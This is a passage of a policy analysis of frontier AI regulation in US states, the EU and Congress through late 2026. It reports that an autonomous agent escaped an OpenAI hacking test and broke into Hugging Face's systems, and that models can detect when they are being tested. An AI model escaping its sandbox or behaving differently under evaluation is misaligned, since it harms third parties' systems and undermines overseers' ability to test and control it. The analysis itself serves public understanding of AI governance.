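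Institutions can adapt too. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* describes regulatory processes that take years while the technology changes faster, but parts of government act much more quickly than that. Bengio and colleagues found that publishing the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, once a year was too slow, so they began issuing updates between editions. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI paused some of its training within weeks of the July 2026 break-in, although it did so voluntarily.

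The closest precedent for AI comes from Italy. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. By the end of the month the Italian data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks while it made changes. The authority relied on the EU's general data protection law, which dates from 2016 and predates the first GPT model. The law applied to ChatGPT because it regulates what organisations do with personal data, whatever technology they use.

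Both regulators moved within days because a legislature had given them the power years earlier, in terms broad enough to cover a product it hadn't foreseen. To allow the same speed for frontier AI, Congress could write lasting duties and emergency powers into the statute and leave thresholds and tests to an agency that can revise them quickly. Congress would still have to pass the statute at its ordinary pace, and the agency would still need tests good enough to adopt.

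## State and European rules for frontier developers

American states allow a rough experiment, because they share nearly the same technical knowledge but differ in their politics. Legislators in Albany and Sacramento can read the same model evaluations, and they hear from the same companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found overlap even among the individual experts involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's first frontier bill and then chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice. If technical readiness decided the timing, states should have adopted similar limits at about the same time.

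The experiment has flaws. States copy one another, so New York's decision to follow California's text isn't an independent result. California, New York and Illinois, which had all approved frontier laws by mid-2026, each had a Democratic governor and legislature. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, found only a dozen AI safety bills, in nine states, among the 1,102 AI bills it followed in 2025.

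| Measure | Scope | Main duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Safety plan, ability to shut down, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Veto, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety plan, incident reports | Signature, September 2025; in force January 2026 |
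| New York RAISE Act | At first, developers spending $100 million on computing; now much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, with faster incident reports | Signature, December 2025; weaker text, March 2026; in force January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Much as in SB 53 | Published safety and child protection plans, incident reports | Failure in the state senate, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers and their outside evaluators | Much as in SB 53, plus compulsory audits | Approval, 2026; audits from 2028 |
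| California SB 813 | Organisations that assess AI risks | Official designation | Passage by the legislature, 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration and independence | Passage by the legislature, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models above 10^23 operations, with stricter duties above 10^25 | Documentation; for the largest models also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
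| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Systems for hiring, credit, medical devices and similar uses | Risk management, testing, human oversight | Postponement to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### One governor, two bills

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, and in both years Democrats controlled the legislature and Gavin Newsom was governor. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The next table compares the text of SB 1047, from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), with the account of SB 53 in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

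| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer needs the ability to shut a model down before training it | No such duty |
| Audits | Every year from January 2026 | None, but large developers report how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
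| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |

For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum first penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. But SB 53 went further in one respect, by requiring large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

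In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although small specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He seems to have meant that regulation should be based on evidence of what models could do and how quickly that was changing.

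Two of these objections apply equally to SB 53, which he later signed. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, and applies regardless of where a system is used. Its only provision addressing the first objection requires a state department to recommend updates every year, which the legislature can ignore. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued at the time that the veto message didn't match the bill, because Newsom said developers must adopt safety protocols and the bill would mainly have made them do so. That summary leaves out the shutdown duty and the ban on risky releases, the parts that most worried the industry.

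#### What the experts contributed

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he was working with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which appeared in June and took no position on any particular bill.

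The report described how quickly reasoning models had improved since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the safeguards were necessary. Models could also often detect that they were being tested, so tests might understate the danger.

Bommasani and colleagues called existing evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc" but did not supply a better one. Their more important contribution was to argue that governments should respond to the "evidence dilemma" by adopting rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The dilemma, an idea they took from the International AI Safety Report, is that a government that acts early may choose useless measures, but if it waits, it may act too late. Newsom had cited thin evidence as a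 reason for rejecting a bill, while his own experts now thought it justified passing a different one.

Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these recommendations, and the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) cited the report as a basis for the law. But the legislature did not follow all of the experts' recommendations, which included outside evaluation. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly audits of whether developers kept to their own safety plans. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that this clause was added and later removed. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the removal came shortly before the final votes. The Senate then approved the bill by 29 to 8 (LegiScan,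 *CA SB53*, 2025).

#### Missing tools or unwelcome burdens?

A lack of technical tools could explain some of the difference between the two bills. No agreed test existed for whether a model posed an "unreasonable" risk, so officials would have struggled to apply a ban on release. Critics also called a full shutdown technically impossible, mainly because developers can't recall copies of models they have given away. The final text of SB 1047 had already addressed much of that complaint by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

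No technical problem explains the other cuts. A state doesn't need a new method to collect a report within 72 hours or impose a larger fine, and New York later kept the 72-hour deadline that California had dropped. The cuts match what companies found burdensome better than what regulators would have found difficult.

A limit can therefore pass without a change in who holds office if its sponsor moves it close enough to the veto holder's position, as the theory of pivotal votes predicts. This case is weak evidence for the hypothesis that technical readiness decides when limits pass, because the new text mostly avoided the need for technical tools.

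However, Newsom might not have signed SB 53 a year earlier, because other circumstances had also changed. In 2024 he could point to safety guidance that a federal institute was preparing under President Biden. By September 2025 Donald Trump was president, and Newsom's office cited the lack of federal AI policy as a reason for the state to act. Models had also become more capable.

### New York weakens its law after passing it

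New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version banned deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislative leaders promised to amend it. New York governors often bargain this way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to use California's text for most of the act and keep several of New York's own provisions.

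Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's memorandum, which said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 describe the covered risks in more detail, and a company that already complies with California's law will find New York's easier to follow. But they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and her stated technical concern does not explain that cut.

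New York's regulator, however, is stronger than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write whatever rules it needs to carry out the law, a power that California's legislature gave to no agency. Large developers must register with the office, help pay for it, and normally send it a quarterly summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models. The department has long regulated banks' cybersecurity. New York gave up much of the law's immediate force, but it created an office that can learn from what companies report.

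The definitions limit which incidents the office will hear about. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its own developer is reportable only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not be reportable. Technical readiness does not explain this gap, because the victim of a break-in can describe it without any special test.

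### Illinois and the auditors

Illinois went further than New York or California. Its SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved in the summer of 2026, requires outside evaluation, a duty similar to those legislators had removed from New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Illinois is unlikely to have had much better auditing methods than the other two states, but it acted later, after Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find software vulnerabilities. CSIS says this made even the Trump administration more concerned about frontier models, so timing may explain the stricter Illinois law as much as differences between the states do.

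The audits in Illinois begin in 2028. A delay like this could act as a small technology-forcing rule by giving auditors time to hire staff and develop methods. California's committee said its own proposal set the first audits for 2030 so that the "nascent industry" of AI auditors could grow to meet the demand.

The choice of dates makes this explanation less convincing. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 proposed audits from 2028, but the final bill of August 2024 moved them up to January 2026, leaving about 16 months to prepare. The committee's version of SB 53 in July 2025 allowed about four and a half years. If legislators had been estimating when auditors would be ready, a bill written a year later should not have needed three times as long. The audits differed somewhat, since SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with a wider set of duties. Even so, bargaining probably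 also affected the dates, because a distant deadline makes a bill easier to accept.

Two California bills address the supply of AI assessors. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. Lehane (2026) endorsed both bills for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September 2026, when the legislature had passed them and they were on their way to Governor Newsom. As he describes them, the bills regulate assessors but do not require frontier developers to hire them.

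Illinois has created demand for audits, and California's legislature has voted for rules on who may supply them. An organisation that qualified in California could presumably work for developers in Illinois, so the two states' rules may complement each other, although nobody planned it. Lehane hopes that California's rules could become the basis for a national system.

The audit requirement is the best support in the states' record for the hypothesis that a political decision creates readiness, but that readiness is still a forecast. Like the car exhaust rules of 1970, the audits have a fixed deadline and suppliers who will profit from them. But the auditors, like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, still have no agreed way to judge whether a safety plan is good enough, and a registration system won't give them one. A federal law that displaced state rules could also cancel the requirement before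 the first audit.

Lehane's endorsements show another way opposition can weaken. He writes that OpenAI had earlier declined to support some of the California bills and changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. No new auditing tool had persuaded it. The company also had commercial reasons to want one set of rules across the country, so its support doesn't guarantee that the rules are demanding.

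### The same duties in Utah

Utah's HB 286 is the clearest case against technical readiness as the explanation for when limits pass. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after a White House letter dated 12 February 2026. Very similar duties had taken effect in California six weeks before the letter. Broadband Breakfast describes the Utah bill's main addition, a child protection plan for chatbots that have at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. Utah officials needed no tool that California lacked. The White House could have asked for an amendment if the problem had been a vague definition or an unworkable test, but it called the bill "unfixable", which left little room for one.

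The letter may not have been the only reason the bill died, but White House opposition may well have stopped Utah's Republican senate from passing it. Hochul, a Democrat, signed New York's RAISE Act despite that opposition, in the same month that Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Utah's Republican legislators seem to have been easier to influence because they belonged to the president's party.

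The dispute does not seem to have hurt the sponsor, Doug Fiefia. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though many other issues could explain that result. If he brings the bill back as a senator in 2027, the tools will be much the same, so politics will probably account for any difference in the outcome.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

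The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. National governments had begun to discuss such systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week after the release, they agreed on a position that would have let the Commission later extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones. ChatGPT's popularity then made the subject urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for direct duties on the developers of foundation models.

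France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young AI companies, feared the cost of binding rules. In December the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

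ChatGPT changed what politicians paid attention to when the AI Act was already well on its way through the legislature, so supporters could add the new rules without starting a separate law. A legislature with no AI bill in progress would have needed much longer. The new rules did not result from a European election or change of government.

The EU also covers more models than the American states do. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models were above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and that about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish these figures, so other models may also be above 10^26.

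#### Writing the code

Negotiators of the EU's AI Act agreed on developers' duties before anyone knew exactly what they would involve. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it gives few details. CSIS attributes the lack of detail to the newness of the technology. The act leaves the specifics to a code of practice, which developers can choose to follow as a way of showing that they comply.

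The Commission's AI Office began the drafting of the code in September 2024. Independent experts led the work, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment on three successive drafts. The code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

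Outside evaluation was as contentious in Europe as in the American states. Companies said that requiring it went beyond the act, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires it with two exceptions, for a model similar to one already considered safe enough and for a developer that can't find suitable evaluators. The second exception keeps the rule workable while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives developers a reason not to search hard for them.

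The code modestly supports the view that a decision to regulate creates technical readiness. A legal deadline led to usable procedures, only ten weeks late, but not to a measure of catastrophic risk. Each developer still sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk.

#### Powers from August 2026

For the first year the duties were binding, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €20 billion, a company could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until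 August 2027 to comply.

On paper, these are the strongest limits any of these governments has adopted for dominant developers, because an official can take a model off the market. It is too early to know whether the Commission will use them against a large American company. Doing so might bring a political reaction from Washington.

### Why Europe postponed the high-risk duties

In July 2026 an EU amending law, the Omnibus, took effect and postponed another part of the AI Act. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

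The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, for example, but companies need standards to know what tests would satisfy a regulator. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to finish by April 2025, and they were still working when it proposed the delay that November. Several countries also had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the duties.

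Political pressure was building at the same time. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness partly blamed regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration was attacking European digital rules in general.

The companies also wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models, but the rules for those models took effect on time. This favours the technical explanation, since the code for those models was finished while the standards for high-risk systems were not. However, the comparison can't separate technical readiness from political influence, because the two sets of rules also affect different companies. The rules for the most powerful models apply to a handful of mostly American developers, while the high-risk duties would have reached thousands of European businesses,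 which have more influence over European governments.

Other details suggest that politics affected how the EU responded to the missing standards. The act already allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards were late, though that would also have taken time. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that the standards and other support were available, or on the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates, which will apply even if the standards are late again. Late standards were probably a real reason for some delay, but they don't explain its length or form.

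The standards are also evidence that a legal deadline does not reliably produce the tools a law needs. The committees writing them work by consensus among national delegations, and many of the delegations' experts come from companies the rules would affect. The code's independent chairs could settle disagreements themselves, which may be why they finished much sooner.

The postponement is weak evidence about limits on dominant developers. The high-risk duties fall mainly on organisations that sell or use hiring tools, credit-scoring systems or medical devices, and most of those organisations have never trained a frontier model. OpenAI or Google would have to meet the duties only when offering a system for one of the listed uses.

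## Congress and the White House, 2025 to December 2026

While three states and the European Union were adopting rules for frontier developers, Congress adopted none. In 2025 the main fight in Washington was over whether to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2026 members of both parties also proposed federal limits, but by early December the outgoing Congress had less than a month left to pass any of them.

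| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate removes a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| Late 2025 | Negotiators leave preemption out of the annual defence bill |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a single national standard |
| Early June 2026 | Trump orders voluntary reviews of new frontier models; Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft bill |
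| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 23 July 2026 | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| September 2026 | Trump and six company heads sign a voluntary accord |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan publishes an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act |

### Preemption without a statute

Supporters of preemption failed twice in 2025, although Republicans controlled both chambers. The Senate rejected preemption 99 to 1 in July, and supporters then tried to put similar language into the defence bill. That attempt failed after substantial resistance from both parties, according to *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Walker.

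Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order also denies part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel a state law.

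The pressure may have had some effect, whether or not EPIC is right. In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that mainly requires companies to give notice, although no court had yet ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought against the original. Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons for the change.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that CCIA assumed the adoption figures itself. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate at which CCIA's president said his real aim was a consistent national approach. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor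 of Utah's failed bill, objected to freezing state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

This dispute resembles the war of attrition described earlier. Without a federal law, the existing state laws stay in force, so delay seems to hurt the companies more than it hurts supporters of state rules. Under that model, the companies would then concede first. But the executive order makes delay less harmful to them, because federal lawyers now challenge state laws at public expense.

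In June 2026 Trahan, a prominent Democrat, gave some ground by agreeing to partner with Obernolte on a bill to preempt state laws. He had tried for months to find a Democratic partner, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking ability had motivated her. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the resulting 269-page bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws about AI development.

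Five days later, Trahan told reporters she would not have begun if she "didn't believe that something needs to happen this year" (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026). *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

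### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July an autonomous agent got out of an internal OpenAI hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company disclosed this on 21 July, and two days later members of Congress introduced two bills.

The break-in can't have produced much of the FRONTIER Act, although the dates make it look as if it produced both bills. The act had grown out of the June draft, and the opening page of the U.S. House of Representatives text is timestamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, the morning after the disclosure. The sponsors did use the break-in to argue for the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes the Republican Erin Houchin as saying that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In August Trahan said in a statement on Capitol Releases that Congress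 must act "before the next major incident".

The AI Kill Switch Act is more closely connected to the break-in, but its wording might exclude the incident. Perhaps Lieu and Moran had written most of the text before OpenAI's disclosure and saw a good moment to introduce it. That would match Kingdon's account, in which people with a solution look for a problem to attach it to.

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would both let an official restrict a model in an emergency, according to the section-by-section summary of the first by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office and Broadband Breakfast's coverage of the second.

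| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security |
| Grounds | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Not covered |
| Length of an order | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final and renewable on a fresh finding | Not fixed in the summary |
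| Highest daily penalty | $10 million per violation | $20 million for defying an emergency order |

The FRONTIER Act could therefore have applied to the unreleased model behind the break-in, but only if the secretary found an imminent risk of a far worse event. The bill would also restrain the government by giving companies a hearing and the right to go to court, and by being the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds. LawAI had complained that officials might otherwise rely on legally doubtful powers that give a company no due process. A president who wants wide discretion might oppose the bill because of these restraints, even if he did not object to limits on AI companies.

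The quickest responses outside Congress were voluntary. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Lehane wrote in September that the company had also isolated its research systems more strongly and expanded monitoring during tests. House Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The companies were not legally required to comply.

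Lehane also proposed that if a model under development or evaluation gets into another organisation's protected systems without permission, its developer must promptly tell the victim in writing. This rule fits the break-in better than the AI Kill Switch Act does. It needs no new test, because a developer that has discovered a break-in can already notify the victim. It is therefore hard to blame missing technology for the lack of such a federal duty in December.

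### Why no bill passed before the election

A focusing event opens a political window only if it changes the position of someone who can block a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) shows where the most important people with that power stood on 15 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

| Person | What he could block | Position |
|---|---|---|
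| Donald Trump | Any bill, by veto | Called the issue a "hoax" and said AI needed no guardrail except a strong, smart president |
| Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | A vote in the House | Companies can "self-police", and a moratorium would give China the lead |
| John Thune, Senate majority leader | A vote in the Senate | Was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but was unsure it would get traction |
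| Ted Cruz, Senate Commerce chairman | A committee vote | Was working towards one, but was unsure of bipartisan agreement |

Trump and Johnson were openly opposed, so even a bill with enough votes in the Senate would have stalled. Democrats could block bills too. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption unless the federal standard was strong. The Senate also had little time before the election, and Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote.

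On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill would require a kill switch controlled by companies, a much weaker measure than Lieu's. Everett and Gold reported that Kennedy considered it the only feasible idea in the near term.

In early 2026, Leicht had predicted another obstacle. He argued that Democrats could wait because they would probably get a better law from the next Congress, and they could campaign on the issue in the meantime. This may be true of some Democrats, but not all. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in July that the country needed a bill that could pass in the current Congress.

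Trump responded with the September accord, which he signed with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal and external auditors and leaves future regulation possible. The accord could be a sign that the break-in and the companies' own warnings had moved Trump a little. The political window seems to have stayed open, because members of Congress kept publishing new proposals in October and November. The accord could still close it, since Kingdon's followers say that attention fades once officials believe they have dealt with a problem.

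Trump also said that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI developers, for example, needed no new law. An inquiry can lead to a binding order, but does not itself constrain companies. The new Senate will have some influence here because it confirms FTC commissioners, and the commission had only two members in August.

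### Was the window open in September?

On 9 September Lehane wrote for OpenAI that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. A week later Everett and Gold, describing what the Senate had the time and votes to do, reported that the window before the midterms was essentially shut. Lehane's claim was partly about the technology. He wanted safeguards in place before AI capabilities outran the institutions that govern them, which would be a reason to hurry even if no bill could pass.

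Everett and Gold were right, judging by the people who could block a bill. Trump dismissed the need for guardrails five days after Lehane's article appeared, and Johnson did the same the next day. Lehane did have evidence of one change, OpenAI's own shift to supporting mandatory rules. A large company's support can make it easier for a legislator to vote yes, but OpenAI could not block a bill itself.

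That support has limits. His article endorsed four California bills by number but no federal bill by name. OpenAI said only that it expected to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". The company can still oppose any particular bill, so its statement is weaker evidence of an open political window than an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act would have been.

### Leicht's case against waiting for a shock

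Before the break-in, Leicht argued in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that people who want AI rules shouldn't count on a disaster, as many do, to make their proposals possible. Better safeguards may prevent the small harms that would give a useful warning, so the first harm people notice could be very large. Near misses attract little attention. Investigators may take so long to trace a cyberattack or an epidemic to AI that politicians have turned to other issues. And the public may react to the wrong problem. He thinks the first shock matters most because politicians form their positions then and seldom rethink them after later shocks.

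The break-in contradicts some of this. A medium-sized warning did occur. A company's own test caused it, so no criminal had to defeat the safeguards first. OpenAI announced that AI was responsible, so nobody had to spend months establishing it. But a criminal group wouldn't announce that it had used AI, so Leicht's point about slow investigations still applies to deliberate misuse.

These events fit his view of near misses fairly well. Mythos had hurt nobody, yet its announcement led Trahan to work on a bill. The break-in, which also seems to have injured nobody, gave sponsors a good argument. Neither event changed the position of any veto holder in the table enough to produce a law. The AI Kill Switch Act supports his worry about poorly targeted responses, because its shutdown power might not apply to the kind of incident its sponsors were reacting to.

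It is too early to judge whether politicians get only one chance to form their views, but the evidence so far points slightly against it. Four months after the break-in, Trahan was still widening the incident reporting in her bill, and OpenAI had come to support some of California's bills.

### One bill before and after the election

The FRONTIER Act allows a closer test of the view that political power decides, because its main author, Trahan, published versions before and after the election. The July bill capped how strict state rules could be, but the outline of 19 November set a minimum instead. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) and Lau and colleagues describe other changes.

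| | Bill, 23 July | Outline, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting | Stricter state laws stand, weaker ones give way |
| Who needs continuing outside assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Developers with at least $5 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
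| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | The developer at first; the Commerce Department once there are enough licensed assessors |
| Assessors' access | Unredacted materials and records at any time | Also on site, with access to internal models and staff |
| If an assessor finds a lasting fault | Referral to the secretary if the risk is imminent | The department can also order a remedy after a hearing |
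| Republican co-author | Jay Obernolte | Not yet signed on |

Some technical evidence did appear between the two dates. METR's November report on Anthropic showed that outsiders could examine unreleased models on a company's premises, at least with the company's consent. OpenAI published figures on how well its agents do research. This evidence could help explain the on-site assessors and the outline's new audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

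New tests and better auditors can't explain the change in preemption, because they don't determine whether a stricter Californian law survives. If anything, progress in federal assessment would strengthen the case for replacing state rules. The difference was that Democrats would control the House. In the summer, Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a hearing from Republican committee chairmen, and Obernolte wanted a Democrat to support preemption. From January, Democrats will chair the committees. Lieu, who will join the party's House leadership, said on 9 November that he would reject a bill that set a federal ceiling.

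The election was probably only one of the causes. Between June and July the sponsors had already narrowed the ban on state laws from AI development in general to three areas. One supporter, quoted in a release on Capitol Releases, said the July bill incorporated much of the feedback on the June draft, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Trahan was therefore under pressure to make concessions to the states before the election. In the election, Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. More states may now pass strict laws, which gives supporters of those laws more reason to want a federal minimum that states can exceed, and the companies more reason to want a federal limit that states can't exceed.

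The election changed what the bill's main author asked for, but the revised bill may still not become law. By early December Trahan had not released the new text. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. The bill could pass the House in January without his support, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate, and letting stricter state laws stand may have made those votes harder to get.

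### What voters said about AI

Crowell & Moring cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters rated "AI and data centers" as crucial or major in deciding how to vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would both have counted toward the 56%. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio.

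A Cato Institute commentary gives reasons to doubt that AI decided many votes. AI ranked last in several NBC exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. In an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their choice for Congress. In Gallup's polling, they ranked tenth out of 11 issues. These results don't contradict the 56%, because a voter can have several major concerns but only one most important one. The shares calling AI and data centres a major factor were also similar across states, at 53% in Mississippi, 55% in Ohio and 57% in Texas.

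When pollsters ask only about AI, they find broad support for rules. In September 64% of Americans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, and in an October survey 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation. Neither figure shows how many would punish a legislator for doing nothing. The first federal law on the subject after the election, which Trump signed on 3 December, dealt with data centres' electricity costs. The exit-poll question had combined AI with data centres, and the law suggests that voters' views on data centres may have had more influence than their views on AI, though Congress had been working on the law since before the election.

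Groups that favoured the industry and groups that favoured regulation also spent money on the campaign through super-PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections (Leicht, 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*). The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, publicly attacked Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Leicht thought this gave Bores free publicity on national television. He also thought Democratic leaders preferred not to quarrel with donors from technology companies, which might have made them more open to preemption.

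The new Congress is less likely than the old one to grant the industry broad preemption. The industry's money may still have changed individual races or made candidates more cautious about what they promised. Most voters were thinking about other issues, so the national result is weak evidence of how well either side's advertising worked.

### The new majorities against the filibuster and the veto

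The table shows what share of Republicans a bill would need at each hurdle if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

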